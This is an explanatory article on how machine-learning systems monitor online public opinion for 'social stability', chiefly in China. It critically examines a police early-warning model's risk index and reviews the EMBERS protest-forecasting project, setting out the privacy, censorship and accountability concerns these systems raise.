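# Machine learning and the monitoring of online public opinion for social stability: how the systems work, what they risk and how they are governed

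## What public-opinion monitoring is and how a system is built

Public-opinion monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of what people say online, for reporting to officials or companies. Governments use it to find out which subjects are spreading on social platforms, how angry people are about them, and whether officials should act. China is a leader in the field, but many other countries also have monitoring programmes. In *Social Media Surveillance*, a study for the American organisation Freedom House, Shahbaz and Funk (2019) counted advanced programmes in at least 40 of the 65 countries they examined.

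Officials usually justify monitoring by pointing to emergencies, rumours, violence and unanswered complaints. People post about a flooded street or a dangerous hospital ward before anyone files a form, so an office that reads those posts can send help sooner. In a notice of 30 July, China's State Council General Office (2016), which serves the cabinet, told every level of government to monitor, assess and answer online opinion about its work. It gave priority to misunderstood policies, matters affecting people's vital interests, shocking failures in everyday services, and disasters. Elsewhere, police and security agencies have more often cited terrorism, child abuse and drug trafficking. Shahbaz and Funk found little if any public evidence that monitoring serves such purposes better than less invasive methods.

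### Polls, brands, moderators and suspects

Public-opinion monitoring covers only what people happen to post, and those people may be few. A pollster puts the same questions to a chosen sample and can estimate from the answers what everyone else thinks. Sanya (2026), in *Using machine learning to build public policy agenda from social media conversations*, searched 56,737 tweets from around the time of Uganda's 2020–21 election for problems the government should take up, when social media users made up 5.6% of the population. Sanya argues for using tweets because surveys, though more representative, are slow and costly, and may be out of date by publication.

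Brand monitoring is the commercial equivalent, in which firms such as Meltwater and Brandwatch tell companies what customers are saying about them. Some of what Chinese local governments buy resembles these firms' services, according to ChinaFile's *Message Control*, an investigation based on some 3,100 procurement notices from 2007 to 2020. Unlike a company, which can apologise or advertise in response to a post, a propaganda department can have the post removed.

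Platform moderation is a company's enforcement of rules on its own site. It uses much the same tools as public-opinion monitoring. *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the technology against online bullying into content identification, user modelling, early warning of spread, and intervention. A criminal investigation, by contrast, starts from a named suspect and some reason for suspicion, and police may then intercept that person's messages.

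Changing the search terms and the recipient is often enough to turn one of these activities into another. This is called function creep, which means using a system for purposes beyond the one it was approved for. Shahbaz and Funk describe American agencies using tools from battlefields and counterterrorism to screen travellers and monitor protesters. They also cite reports that London police compiled secret files on nearly 9,000 activists, many without a criminal background, using location tracking and sentiment analysis of their posts.

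### Three Chinese terms

The Chinese word for what is monitored is *yuqing*, which is usually, but poorly, translated as "public opinion". The literary scholar Perry Link told ChinaFile that it means, roughly, what the ruled say about matters that concern their rulers. In *Yuqing*, Hu and Chen (2017) call it a controlled variant of public opinion. They argue that yuqing monitoring began as a way for leaders to learn what people thought online and drifted towards eliminating online opinion itself.

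Stability maintenance (*weiwen*) is the Chinese state's term for preventing protest, disorder and petitioning (taking grievances to higher authorities). Officials are personally accountable for it. *Preserving Stability* (Qian, 2012) describes a county in Hunan province that withheld 150 yuan a month from local Party leaders' wages and repaid it at the end of the year if no unrest had occurred. Under Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, officials have come to treat this work more and more as a part of national security, according to *Stability*, a 2025 entry in the Decoding China dictionary.

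Public-opinion guidance, which may follow monitoring, means steering the discussion by deleting, demoting, promoting or posting content. Bandurski, in *Guidance of Public Opinion*, traces the phrase to the aftermath of the crackdown of June 1989, when Party leaders blamed sympathetic news coverage for the growth of the student protests. At first editors had to follow this guidance, but since 2017 regulations have also required ordinary members of online chat groups to "adhere to correct guidance".

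### Collecting, cleaning and sorting

Suppose a woman in a Chinese county town writes on Weibo, a microblogging platform: "Thank you, County People's Hospital! Six hours in the corridor. My father has never rested so well." In a typical system, her post would pass through seven stages: collection, cleaning, topic detection, sentiment labelling, measurement of spread, scoring and alert, and official response. *On the Monitoring, Analysis, and Management of Network Public Opinion* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) describes much the same chain and adds that operators run it as a cycle, so each round of collection picks up the effects of the last response.

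Posts are collected by a crawler, a program that visits web pages and copies them, usually using a list of keywords. Buyers want this collection to be broad and fast. ChinaFile found that a court in Tibet asked for at least 30,000 websites and 3,000 forums, and that a county police bureau in Fujian wanted new posts in under a minute. The woman's post turns up because she wrote out the hospital's name. A keyword search would have missed it if she had used a local nickname or posted only a photograph of the corridor. Crawlers also tend to collect more than the text of a post. The Sanya project needed only topics, but its dataset also held each author's identifier, handle, location and follower count.

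Cleaning prepares the text for counting. Chinese has no spaces between words, so software must first split each sentence into words. It then discards links, symbols and words too common to be informative. Cleaning also changes whose opinions are counted. Sanya removed every non-English word from the Ugandan tweets, including anything written in Luganda or Swahili. In *Using LLMs to Infer Non-Binary COVID-19 Sentiments of Chinese Micro-bloggers* (2025), removing duplicates reduces a collection of about four million Weibo posts to roughly three million, so the reported volume depends on whether an analyst counts duplicates.

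Next comes the question of what the posts are about. A topic model groups texts by the words they share. The classic method, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats every text as a mixture of topics and every topic as a list of words with probabilities:

P(word in text) = Σₖ P(word | topic k) × P(topic k | text)

Only the words are visible, so the software searches for the topics and mixtures that would make those words most likely. An analyst then reads the top words of each topic and names it. With LDA, the analyst must also choose the number of topics beforehand. If the number is too small, the corridor complaint ends up in a general "hospital" topic with job advertisements and flu advice. If it is too large, complaints about waiting times are split among several topics, each too small to attract notice. Sanya built models of several sizes and compared how closely related the words in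 their topics were. Sanya also tried Top2Vec, a newer method that places texts of similar meaning close together and finds the number of clusters automatically.

### Labelling sentiment

Sentiment analysis automatically labels a text as positive, negative or neutral, or by emotion. Early systems used word lists and hand-written rules, and a rule that counts "thank you" as praise would classify the woman as a satisfied patient. Later, developers trained classifiers. People label thousands of examples, and the software extracts the statistical patterns that separate the labels. Many developers now use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on very large amounts of text that can classify, summarise, translate and write on instruction. An LLM needs no special training data for this task and has become cheap to use. The Weibo study of COVID-19 sentiment used Llama 3 8B, a small model that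 the researchers ran locally.

Irony is still hard for recent models. Zhou (2026), in *Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers*, gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K3, 300 statements in both formal wording and the mock-approving style common on Chinese social media. The models had to flag toxicity, discrimination or suspected misinformation, a different task from sentiment labelling but one that irony also makes harder. The error rate rose from 10.9% on the formal versions to 23.5% on the ironic ones. An explicit warning about irony in the instructions cut the error rate by 9.6 percentage points in the four models that received it. Some of the measured errors may be faults in the answer key, because outside annotators agreed with it only weakly on the ironic versions.

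One way to detect sarcasm is to consider the writer's past comments as well. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling*, use the example of a Weibo user who repeats Chengdu's official slogan, "the happiest city", in a discussion of the city's lack of sunshine. The sentence alone could be sincere, so their model also uses the user's history, including a "sarcasm rate", the share of past comments that were sarcastic. It reached an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.91 out of 1. That score probably overstates how well the model would work on real comments, since the researchers generated much of their data artificially and made exactly half of it sarcastic, whereas sarcasm made up under 3% of one earlier collection of real comments. More importantly, the system needs a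 profile of the person who wrote a comment to label even one sentence.

Mistakes on single posts often don't cancel out in the totals. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the error was more often a missed difference than a false one. By picking the model and rewording the instructions, the researchers could also produce a false finding for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. A health bureau that wanted to show falling anger at its hospitals could probably do so through its choice of model and instructions, without altering any posts.

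### Measuring spread

By evening a few hundred people have reposted the complaint. Analysts draw this as a network, with accounts as points and reposts as lines, and look for the accounts that most of the reposts passed through. To estimate how the complaint will spread, early researchers borrowed models from epidemiology. In the simplest of these, each person is susceptible, infected or recovered, and every contact with an infected person carries the same risk.

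People do not pass on news quite as they pass on influenza. Meng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Spreading dynamics of information on online social networks*, worked from data on WeChat, Weibo and Twitter and propose that the chance of reposting a message on seeing it for the *x*th time is

β(x) = α · x · (1 − γ)^(x^ω)

Here α is the message's importance, γ is the average share of friends that two connected users have in common (0.24 on WeChat), and researchers fit ω for each message. The factor *x* accounts for persuasion by repetition. The last factor shrinks as more of a user's friends see the message, because fewer people are left to tell. With ω set to 1, the chance rises from 0.76α at the first sighting to 1.33α at the fourth and then declines. For over half of the WeChat messages, the peak came at the second or third sighting. This helps explain why most bursts die out. Even the large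 outbreaks in the data involved at most 0.04% of the network.

Speed is the useful signal for an early-warning system. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which Shulman and colleagues predicted later popularity from just the time a post or product took to reach its first five adopters. Their predictions were over 70% accurate on four platforms, in balanced tests where guessing would score 50%. But a sudden burst of activity is a poor guide to total activity. Wu (2026), in *Uncovering Non-Normality in Information Flow*, analysed about 58,000 repost networks on X, formerly Twitter, and found that strongly one-directional forwarding was associated with a sharp peak in activity rather than a large total. Officials cannot tell from speed or size whether the father really waited six hours.

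### Scores and alerts

A risk index combines volume, spread, sentiment and other measures of a discussion into one number, with weights that the designer chooses. The system issues an early warning when that number passes a threshold. Systems also use score thresholds to label posts or people as risky. Some alerts don't use an index. One Chinese office in ChinaFile's collection specified five triggers: a large number of reposts, a sensitive keyword, a post by an influential account, activity on a website with a history of incidents, and the approach of a politically sensitive anniversary.

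An alert about something harmless is a false positive, and a real event that drew no alert is a false negative. Lowering the alert threshold reduces missed events but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Buyers' demands can hide this trade-off. A Beijing district asked for early warnings with an accuracy of at least 80%, which could mean the share of alerts that prove right or the share of real incidents caught. When incidents are rare, most alerts can be false even if the system is accurate. An official who loses pay over unrest has good reason to set the threshold low, because false alarms mostly harm other people, whose posts come under scrutiny.

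### The official response

The alert usually arrives with a report. In *OPOR-Bench*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide such reports into a title, a summary, a timeline, an analysis of what the public and institutions are saying, and suggestions for action. They had five language models write reports on 463 disasters and other crises. The titles and suggestions scored well, but the dates given for when discussion took off and faded scored only 1.25 on a five-point scale. The analysis of opinions got worse as the number of posts grew, and markedly worse beyond about 700. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

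The 2016 notice gives the hospital's superiors 48 hours to answer ordinary concerns and 24 hours to hold a press conference after a major incident, and it makes responses part of officials' assessments. A second rule that November required a first response to major incidents within five hours, according to China Daily's *New regulation on government transparency has welcome details* (2016). Zhejiang Online (2017) published an analysis of some 600 cases from 2016 in which governments responded to 87%, more than half of them within a day. The figures don't show how many of those replies solved the problem.

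Procurement notices use "handling" (*chuzhi*) public opinion to cover very different acts. The hospital could apologise and hire another doctor. It could bury the complaint under friendlier posts. ChinaFile found a real hospital in Chengdu seeking at least 50 paid commenters. Or it could try to have the post deleted, though most offices lack the authority to do this themselves. Even the national tax administration planned to send links to the internet regulator and request removal. All three responses may produce the same falling curve in the next round of collection, so a manager who judges success by the curve cannot tell whether the hospital fixed the problem or the complaint was buried or deleted.

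### From what people say to who says it

Aggregate monitoring tracks what people are saying, such as a doubling of complaints about waiting times this month, while individual monitoring tracks who is saying it, such as a woman who has complained four times and knows two other families. Aggregate monitoring often doesn't need names, but the seven stages still produce information about individuals. The crawler stores identifiers, the sarcasm model needs a personal history, and the repost network reveals influential accounts. The response can then turn aggregate monitoring into individual monitoring, because under the 2016 notice, officials who come across seriously harmful rumours are to hand the leads to the police.

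Governments also have a practical reason to monitor people rather than individual posts. Blake Miller, a political scientist, told ChinaFile that a government with limited resources can watch the 500 people whose posts spread widely instead of 50,000 reposts. The Tianjin Center for Disease Control and Prevention wanted to follow "5,000 sensitive Weibo accounts".

Such monitoring raises four concerns. Privacy is at stake as soon as the post is collected, even though it was public. The woman was telling her neighbours about her father's illness and did not expect an office to store her post with her location and past remarks. If officials respond by deleting or burying a complaint that may well be true, that is censorship. If they use the same records to find people who criticise them or might organise others, that is surveillance of dissent. Such surveillance can suppress dissent without any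 arrests, through what lawyers call a chilling effect: people give up lawful speech or association because they expect to be watched or punished.

The last concern is accountability. If the software mistakes the woman's irony for a malicious rumour, someone should have to notice, correct the record and answer for the consequences. But she does not know that a score exists. The vendor can blame the threshold its customer chose, and the customer can blame the vendor's software. Shahbaz and Funk warn that false positives can put innocent people on government watch lists without their knowledge, which leaves them little chance of getting the mistake corrected.

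## An early-warning model built for Chinese police

*Risk Early Warning for Police-Related Online Public Opinion Based on Deep Learning* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that would compute an hourly risk index for each online discussion of a police incident and alert police public-relations officers when the index got too high. The office monitoring complaints about a police force may therefore belong to that force. All five researchers work at the China People's Police University in Langfang. They tested the calculations on past incidents, but the warning system is only a proposal, and they report no police force using it.

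The paper traces public opinion about the police to misconduct or negligence by officers, and lists its risks as prejudice, damage to reputation and social disorder. The index doesn't distinguish between these harms, even though disorder can get people hurt, while a force may deserve its bad reputation.

### The incidents and the texts

The researchers chose 15 incidents from December 2019 to early 2024 and wrote a crawler to collect what people had posted about them. After cleaning the data, they had 450,097 texts. About 65% came from Weibo, 20% from the news app Toutiao and 15% from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site.

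Several of the incidents involve officers accused of rape, violence against a girlfriend, beating a disabled person while drunk, or protecting a gang leader. In another, police shot dead an elderly woman who had attacked them with a knife. But the list also includes a Starbucks branch that turned away on-duty officers, the resignation of an anti-fraud officer known as Lao Chen, and the fourth Chinese People's Police Day, an official celebration of the force in January 2024.

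### Criticism counts as negative

Three graduate students in computer science labelled 5,888 texts as positive, negative or neutral to train the sentiment classifier. Two people labelled each text independently, and a senior researcher settled disagreements. The labellers agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure that corrects for chance agreement) of 0.85 out of 1.

The guidelines define "positive" as support or praise for the police, "negative" as criticism, questioning or anger, and "neutral" as objective statements and news reports. A post asking why nobody answered an emergency call is therefore labelled negative, whether or not anyone answered it. The high kappa shows that the annotators applied these definitions consistently, but it does not measure whether the definitions are good.

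*Research on Public Opinion Analysis Methods* (Ma, Li and Li, 2024) comes from an earlier project that the same university ran jointly with a county police bureau. It examines comments on a 2022 assault in the city of Tangshan, where men beat women at a barbecue restaurant. In its example of a negative comment, the commenter asks, among other things, why the police don't go out immediately when they receive a call. Its positive example is a request for more street patrols. Both commenters want more policing, but the first blames the police for the lack of it.

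Wang and colleagues compared three ways of applying their labels automatically. The simplest used a sentiment dictionary of 41,738 general terms and 896 terms from texts about the police. Each word has a score, which a negation reverses and an adverb such as "very" multiplies. An exclamation mark doubles the score of the whole sentence. The dictionary lists "evil forces" as negative, so a post thanking the police for arresting evil forces could easily be mislabelled. This method labelled 58.9% of the test texts correctly, compared with about a third for random guessing among three equally common labels.

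The second method was a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes words in order and updates a running summary after each one. Training adjusts what the summary keeps and drops. This helps with sentences such as "The police came, but two hours late", in which the end changes the meaning of the beginning. The LSTM got 87.9% right.

The best method was a CNN-BiLSTM, with 90.5% accuracy. Its convolutional neural network (CNN) scans short runs of neighbouring words for informative phrases, and an LSTM then processes the results both forwards and backwards. The test set held a tenth of the 5,888 samples, so the CNN-BiLSTM classified about 15 more texts correctly than the plain LSTM. If its 9.5% error rate also held for the full collection, it would have mislabelled about 43,000 texts.

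### From hourly counts to a colour

The index combines sentiment with other indicators recorded for every hour of an incident, including the number of posts, reposts, comments and likes, how many people took part, how many followers they had, and whether anyone had died or been hurt. Four steps turn these indicators into an alert level.

The first step gives each indicator a weight according to how unevenly it is spread over time. Entropy measures the evenness. In its standard form, if p_ij is the share of indicator j's total that falls in hour i, and there are n hours,

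e_j = −(1 / ln n) × Σᵢ p_ij ln p_ij

w_j = (1 − e_j) / Σₖ (1 − e_k)

Suppose that 10, 10, 10 and 70 comments arrive in four successive hours. The entropy of this indicator is 0.68, which gives it a substantial weight. If 80% of posts are negative in every hour, the entropy of that indicator is 1 and its weight is zero, although a police chief might well find the steady 80% more worrying. Wang and colleagues prefer entropy weights because they avoid subjective judgement. Nobody sets the weights by hand, but the researchers still chose the indicators, and the weights depend on how unevenly each indicator is spread over time rather than on how much danger it signals.

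The published weights are also hard to check. The text refers to 23 indicators, but the table that should define them lists 15, and the table of weights has 27 entries under different codes. In 25 of those entries, the weight is about 0.266 times (1 − e_j). By that ratio, W6, with an entropy of 0.2545, should have a weight of about 0.199, but the table gives 0.0802. W11 doesn't fit the ratio either, and the weights add up to 1.053 instead of 1. Even at 0.0802, W6 has the largest weight, but readers can't tell what it measures because the codes don't match.

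The second step, known as TOPSIS, combines the weighted indicators into one score for each hour. It compares the hour with two imaginary ones. One has the highest-risk value found anywhere in the data on every indicator, and the other has the lowest-risk value on every indicator. (Wang and colleagues call these the "best" and "worst" values, but since their score rises with risk, "best" has to mean riskiest.) If D⁺ is the distance to the first and D⁻ the distance to the second, the hour's score is

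C = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose it combines two equally weighted indicators, the volume of posts and the negative share, both scaled from 0 to 1. A small, angry discussion with a volume of 0.2 and a negative share of 0.9 would score about 0.53. A huge, mostly friendly discussion with a volume of 0.9 and a negative share of 0.2 would get the same score.

In the third step, the researchers add up the hourly scores from the start of the incident. The running total is the risk index.

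Finally, a method called k-means sorts the totals into four groups, a number chosen by the analyst. The software looks for four centres that put the totals as close as possible to their nearest centre. Each total belongs to the group with the nearest centre, so the thresholds fall halfway between neighbouring centres. For example, the border between "Mild" and "Moderate" is (0.4839 + 1.504) / 2, or about 0.994.

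| Level | Colour | Cluster centre | Range of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Blue | 0.4839 | 0 to 0.994 |
| Moderate | Yellow | 1.504 | 0.994 to 2.251 |
| Severe | Orange | 2.997 | 2.251 to 4.196 |
| Dangerous | Red | 5.395 | 4.196 and above |

An incident is rated "Dangerous" when its index is closer to the highest of the four cluster centres than to the second highest. K-means would have produced a top group even if all 15 incidents had been harmless.

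Because the third step adds up the hourly scores, a discussion can raise the alarm just by lasting long enough. A dull discussion that scores 0.05 an hour reaches a total of 4.2 after 84 hours, or three and a half days, and is rated "Dangerous". An intense one that scores 0.5 an hour and ends after four hours reaches 2.0, which is only "Moderate". No hourly score is below zero, so the total can never fall, and a discussion that has turned red stays red after everyone has lost interest, unless somebody resets the count. A system that starts counting a day earlier will also usually arrive at a higher total.

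### Forecasting the index

An early-warning system should raise the alarm before the index passes a threshold, so Wang and colleagues trained another network to predict the cumulative index from the previous 12 hours of indicators. Like the earlier network, it combines a CNN with an LSTM, but it works on hourly figures instead of words. It also has an attention mechanism, which gives some parts of the input more weight than others. The full name is SSA-CNN-LSTM-Attention, where SSA stands for the Sparrow Search Algorithm, a trial-and-error method modelled on foraging birds. The researchers used it only to choose the size of the attention layer, a number between 1 and 500.

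The preferred model's average error ranged from 4.2% for Police Day to 116.8% for the domestic violence case. The second figure is so high because the index in that case was close to zero, which made a small miss a large percentage. In index points, the average miss was only 0.121. The average miss did not exceed 0.2 points in any of the 15 incidents, and a miss of that size would seldom change the colour. The plain LSTM, a simpler model, did better on the fatal shooting, with an error of 8.8% against 10.3% for the preferred model.

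The index is a running total, so it is easy to predict. A forecast that it will stay where it is would miss by no more than the next hour's score. Wang and colleagues compare their model with four other neural networks but not with this simple rule. On the Police Day data, their model missed by 0.153 points on average. For the no-change rule to do that badly over the ten days of data, or 240 hours, the index would have to climb by nearly 37 points, but the centre of the highest cluster is 5.395. The no-change rule would probably have been more accurate than the model, provided that the model predicts one hour ahead and that the test covered the whole incident.

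Wang and colleagues acknowledge that all their models make larger errors in the early stages of sudden, short-lived incidents, because there is too little data. This is when a warning would be most useful. The system also needs 12 hours of input, so the five-hour deadline for a first official response to a major incident would pass before it had collected enough data. Online discussion can move just as fast. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Research on the evolution of college online public opinion risk*, examined the anger at a Sichuan University student who had wrongly accused a man on the subway of photographing her. Their own risk index peaked five hours after the story broke.

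As remedies, Wang and colleagues suggest transferring what a model has learned from well-documented past incidents, or using methods that need few examples. Using information about the person who posted is another way to forecast earlier. In *Early Prediction and Empirical Research of Network Public Opinion Information Heat* (2024), Liu, Zhang and colleagues, from the same research centre, tried to predict soon after publication how much attention a Weibo post would attract. Their best model was right 92.4% of the time, and the indicators they examined included the user's past posts. As with sarcasm detection, an earlier warning may require keeping a file on the person who posted.

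### Does the index measure risk?

The network predicts a risk index that the researchers computed from the same indicators they feed into the network. A perfect forecast would show that the software had learned to predict the result of their formula a little ahead of time. It would not show whether people were going to protest, riot or get hurt, because the data contain no such outcomes. Deaths and injuries appear only as an input describing the original incident. Researchers elsewhere have checked forecasts against protests that did or did not take place, but this model has no comparable test.

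Under the proposed rule that "Severe" triggers an alert, the system would have issued one for Police Day, a celebration of the police. For each incident, Wang and colleagues give the average error both in index points and as a percentage of the true index. Dividing the first by the second gives a rough average of the index, weighted towards the hours with larger errors. This average is about 4 for Police Day, near the top of "Severe", compared with about 1.7 for the fatal shooting, about 1.3 for the rape allegation and less than 0.4 for the officer accused of protecting a gang. Peaks may have been higher in every case. The high figure for Police Day suggests that the index measures attention rather than danger.

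The choice of incidents is also a problem, because all 15 had already attracted attention when the researchers picked them. Most complaints about the police probably fade within hours, and without a sample of those, nobody can work out how often the system would raise a false alarm or how many serious cases it would miss.

Other Chinese early-warning papers have much the same design. *Risk Assessment and Early Warning of Network Public Opinion* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies entropy weights, TOPSIS and k-means to scandals about the conduct of university staff, and leaves checking the accuracy of the resulting risk levels to future work. *The emergency network public opinion risk identification and early warning model* (Chen and Yuan, 2025) tries a four-level index on four disasters. Chen and Yuan judge the results credible partly because these agree with "real-world experience and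 subjective feelings".

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a public-opinion risk index has no generally accepted definition. They built theirs from the overall volume of discussion, the number of Weibo comments and the amount of negative sentiment. They then simulated an official intervention by cutting the index by 30%, 50% or 70% at its second peak and running the forecast from there. The forecast settled sooner, which they took as evidence for prompt intervention. But the simulated intervention was just a reduction in the index, and they say this reduction could represent an announcement, a response or control of radical comments.

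An alternative is to take the risk levels from a source other than the formula. In *Risk identification and assessment of Internet public opinion on public emergencies*, You, Pan and Zhu (2025) asked experts to grade 105 past events over several anonymous rounds, then looked for factors associated with the grades. Expert opinion is not a record of what happened after each event, but it is at least not calculated from the inputs. The duration of a discussion had no significant effect, which casts some doubt on an index that rises with every hour a discussion lasts.

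This weakness is known in the field. In *Review of Early Warning for Online Public Opinion*, Di, Zhong and Shi (2023) examined 52 publications. They say the main methods give accurate warnings in suitable settings, but that the validation is one-sided. They also found no authoritative standard for comparing systems.

### When the risk is an allegation against an officer

None of the indicators that Wang and colleagues name records whether an allegation is true. A woman's report that an officer raped her adds to the index just as a malicious invention would. If many people believe her and demand an investigation, their posts count as negative and the index rises faster. The proposed alert then goes to public-relations officers by email, text message or an internal platform, so that they can "guide public opinion effectively". The design has no step for passing the allegation to an investigator.

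Wang and colleagues look most closely at the case of a former police chief sentenced to 12 years in prison in connection with the Tangshan assault. One of the most frequent terms in the discussion was "protective umbrella", Chinese slang for an official who shields criminals. Negative sentiment predominated on all three platforms, and the index rose to "Severe". The court had already sentenced him by then, so much of this anger was presumably in line with the verdict. A police force that read the orange alert as a threat to stability would treat support for a court's decision as a problem.

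There is still a reasonable case for warnings. Wang and colleagues want the police to move from passive monitoring to timely, targeted action, and some timely actions would serve the public. A police chief who learned within an hour that a local complaint about an officer had become national news could suspend the officer, secure the video recordings and announce an outside inquiry. If the story was false, the force could publish the evidence before a mob went looking for the wrong person. The case is stronger in disasters, because negative posts may come from people who need help. He and Ma's *Security Monitoring and Early Warning of Negative Public Opinion on Social Networks* builds a warning model from posts about the 2023 floods in Hebei province. Yet it recommends measures to reduce internet users' negative emotions, which could include hiding the posts as well as rescue and drainage.

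Zhang and Li, in *Prediction and Guidance of Negative Public Opinion Dissemination*, treat fear in a similar way. They collected posts about a driver who rammed pedestrians in the city of Zhuhai in November 2024. They counted a demand to punish the murderer severely as positive and a post calling the event terrifying as negative. When hourly negative posts pass a warning line, officials are supposed to guide opinion in a positive direction at once. Expressions of fear therefore count toward the warning, though fear after such an attack is hardly a sign of disloyalty or a threat to order.

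The most specific advice on what to do after a warning comes from another police college. In *Research on Public Opinion Hotspot Theme Identification and Guidance Strategies* (August 2026), Bo Wang describes software that finds the themes of a discussion, measures the emotions attached to each and suggests a response. Some suggestions would help the public. For example, in a dispute over the safety of electric-car batteries, the advice is for regulators to explain the testing standards and for the company's managers to talk to car owners and accept responsibility for their worries.

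For a public safety incident, the advice is that officials should release verifiable information from the scene in the first 12 hours, then steer attention towards reforming the system and keep emotions from building up around accountability. Reform may prevent the next accident, but people who ask who was responsible for this one are asking a legitimate question, and the software would help officials draw attention away from it. Bo Wang's own analysis suggests that this may be difficult, because touching stories about the rescue did not offset the demand for accountability.

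A faster response is also less certain to calm people down than these papers assume. You and colleagues tested the speed of the government's response as a factor and found no significant effect on the outcome. Their test was simple and covered 105 events, so it may have missed an effect, particularly if governments respond fastest to the worst events. A better test would need records of what officials did after each warning and what happened to the person who complained. Wang and colleagues could not supply such records because their system had not sent any warnings.

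## Can protest be predicted? The EMBERS forecasts and China's blank-paper protests

The Langfang researchers tested their police model on past incidents but never used it to send warnings. EMBERS, a forecasting system funded by the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), sent about 40 a day. From November 2012 it emailed IARPA forecasts of protests, strikes and other unrest in ten Latin American countries, and outside analysts checked them against what happened. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes the system's design and first 15 months. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reviews nearly four years of operation, including the protests the system missed.

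### Five models and one stream of alerts

An EMBERS alert gave a day, a city, a reason for the protest, the kind of people likely to take part (such as students or farmers) and a probability. Five models proposed alerts independently.

The planned-protest model detected announcements of protests by searching news sites, blogs, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Software converted expressions like "next Saturday" into calendar dates. To avoid false alarms, the model ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets.

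The volume model counted protest-related words in tweets and news. It combined these counts with exchange rates, the number of people using Tor (software that hides a user's identity and location) and figures from two automated databases of political events, ICEWS and GDELT. Its method was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

P(unrest) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

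Each x is an input, such as the day's count of the word "strike", and each b is a weight fitted to past data. A penalty on large weights pushed many of them to zero, so only the more useful inputs remained.

A fixed word list misses new grievances, so another model built its list from tweets. It started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", collected tweets containing them, added the words that stood out in those tweets, and repeated the search until the list stopped changing, usually after three to five rounds. In Venezuela in 2014, the model added "toilet paper" to the list because people were protesting about a shortage of it.

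The cascade model followed chains of tweets in which one user posted on a topic and a follower soon did the same. It used the chains' size and duration to estimate the chance of a protest the next day. The baseline model used only the record of past protests. It predicted that any combination of place, cause, group and weekday that had occurred at least twice in the previous three months would occur again.

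A fusion program then merged duplicates, filled in missing details with the most likely values based on past data, and dropped alerts with low predicted scores. Analysts could adjust the cut-off score. Some wanted as many alerts as possible to sift by hand, while others wanted a few reliable ones for research on a particular country.

### How well it did

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, compiled the record of protests used to score the EMBERS forecasts. Its analysts read newspapers and listed every protest they found in a monthly Gold Standard Report, and the EMBERS team had no part in this. An alert could match a recorded event if both were in the same country, the predicted date was within seven days of the real one, and EMBERS had sent the alert before the newspaper report appeared. Each match earned up to four points for getting the date, place, reason and group right. Software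 then paired alerts with events to maximise the total score.

In the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues report in detail, 69% of alerts matched an event (the precision) and 82% of events had a matching alert (the recall). The balance varied by country. In Brazil every recorded event had an alert, but 55% of alerts matched nothing. Muthiah and colleagues give the overall results at three checkpoints:

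| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | IARPA's target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Average lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
| Average quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

These are good results for forecasts made in advance and scored by outsiders, but the scoring was generous in two ways. Lead time was measured to the newspaper report, not to the protest, so an alert sent on Tuesday about a march on Monday had a one-day lead if the newspaper reported the march on Wednesday. An alert for the wrong city could also count, at a lower score, and these countries together had hundreds of protests a month.

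A fairer test compares EMBERS with a forecast that simply assumes the recent past will repeat itself. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points higher than this baseline's under the lenient rules, and 1.0 higher when the predicted city had to be within 300 kilometres of the real one. In quiet months such as November 2013, there was little difference. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the five models separately, the baseline scored 3.0 for quality, level with the cascade model and ahead of the other three, which suggests that much Latin American protest was routine.

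Governments most want to foresee unusual protests, such as those that began in Brazil in June 2013 over a rise in bus fares and drew in millions of people. The 2014 paper's abstract presents EMBERS's performance there as a success, saying that it forecast both the rise and the decline in incidents. Muthiah and colleagues make a more modest claim, that the system missed the start but then forecast the protests' growth and geographical spread. About 68% of its alerts in that period came from the planned-protest model, which means that EMBERS was by then collecting dates that organisers had published.

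Some failures had mundane causes. In early 2015 the team replaced the software that interpreted dates and adapted its Spanish rules for Portuguese by translating them. The translation worked badly, so the planned-protest model missed many announcements, and EMBERS failed to forecast a sudden rise in Brazilian protests that drew around a million people. In Mexico, people angry about the disappearance of 43 students planned a day of protest for 1 December 2014, the anniversary of the president's inauguration. EMBERS predicted a nationwide event but not its size or the cities involved, possibly because it could not read the hashtag "#1Dmx" as a date.

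Other events may be impossible for any such system to forecast. Muthiah and colleagues sort unrest by whether its cause and its timing are known in advance. Planned marches are the easiest to forecast. Spontaneous protests have a known cause but no set date, because they start only after a trigger such as a video of police brutality. Forecasters cannot yet tell which incidents will set off a protest.

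Social media helped EMBERS find more protests, but the earliest announcements tended to come from traditional media. When the team removed social media and kept only sources such as news and blogs, recall fell by a third, while the average lead time rose by 30%.

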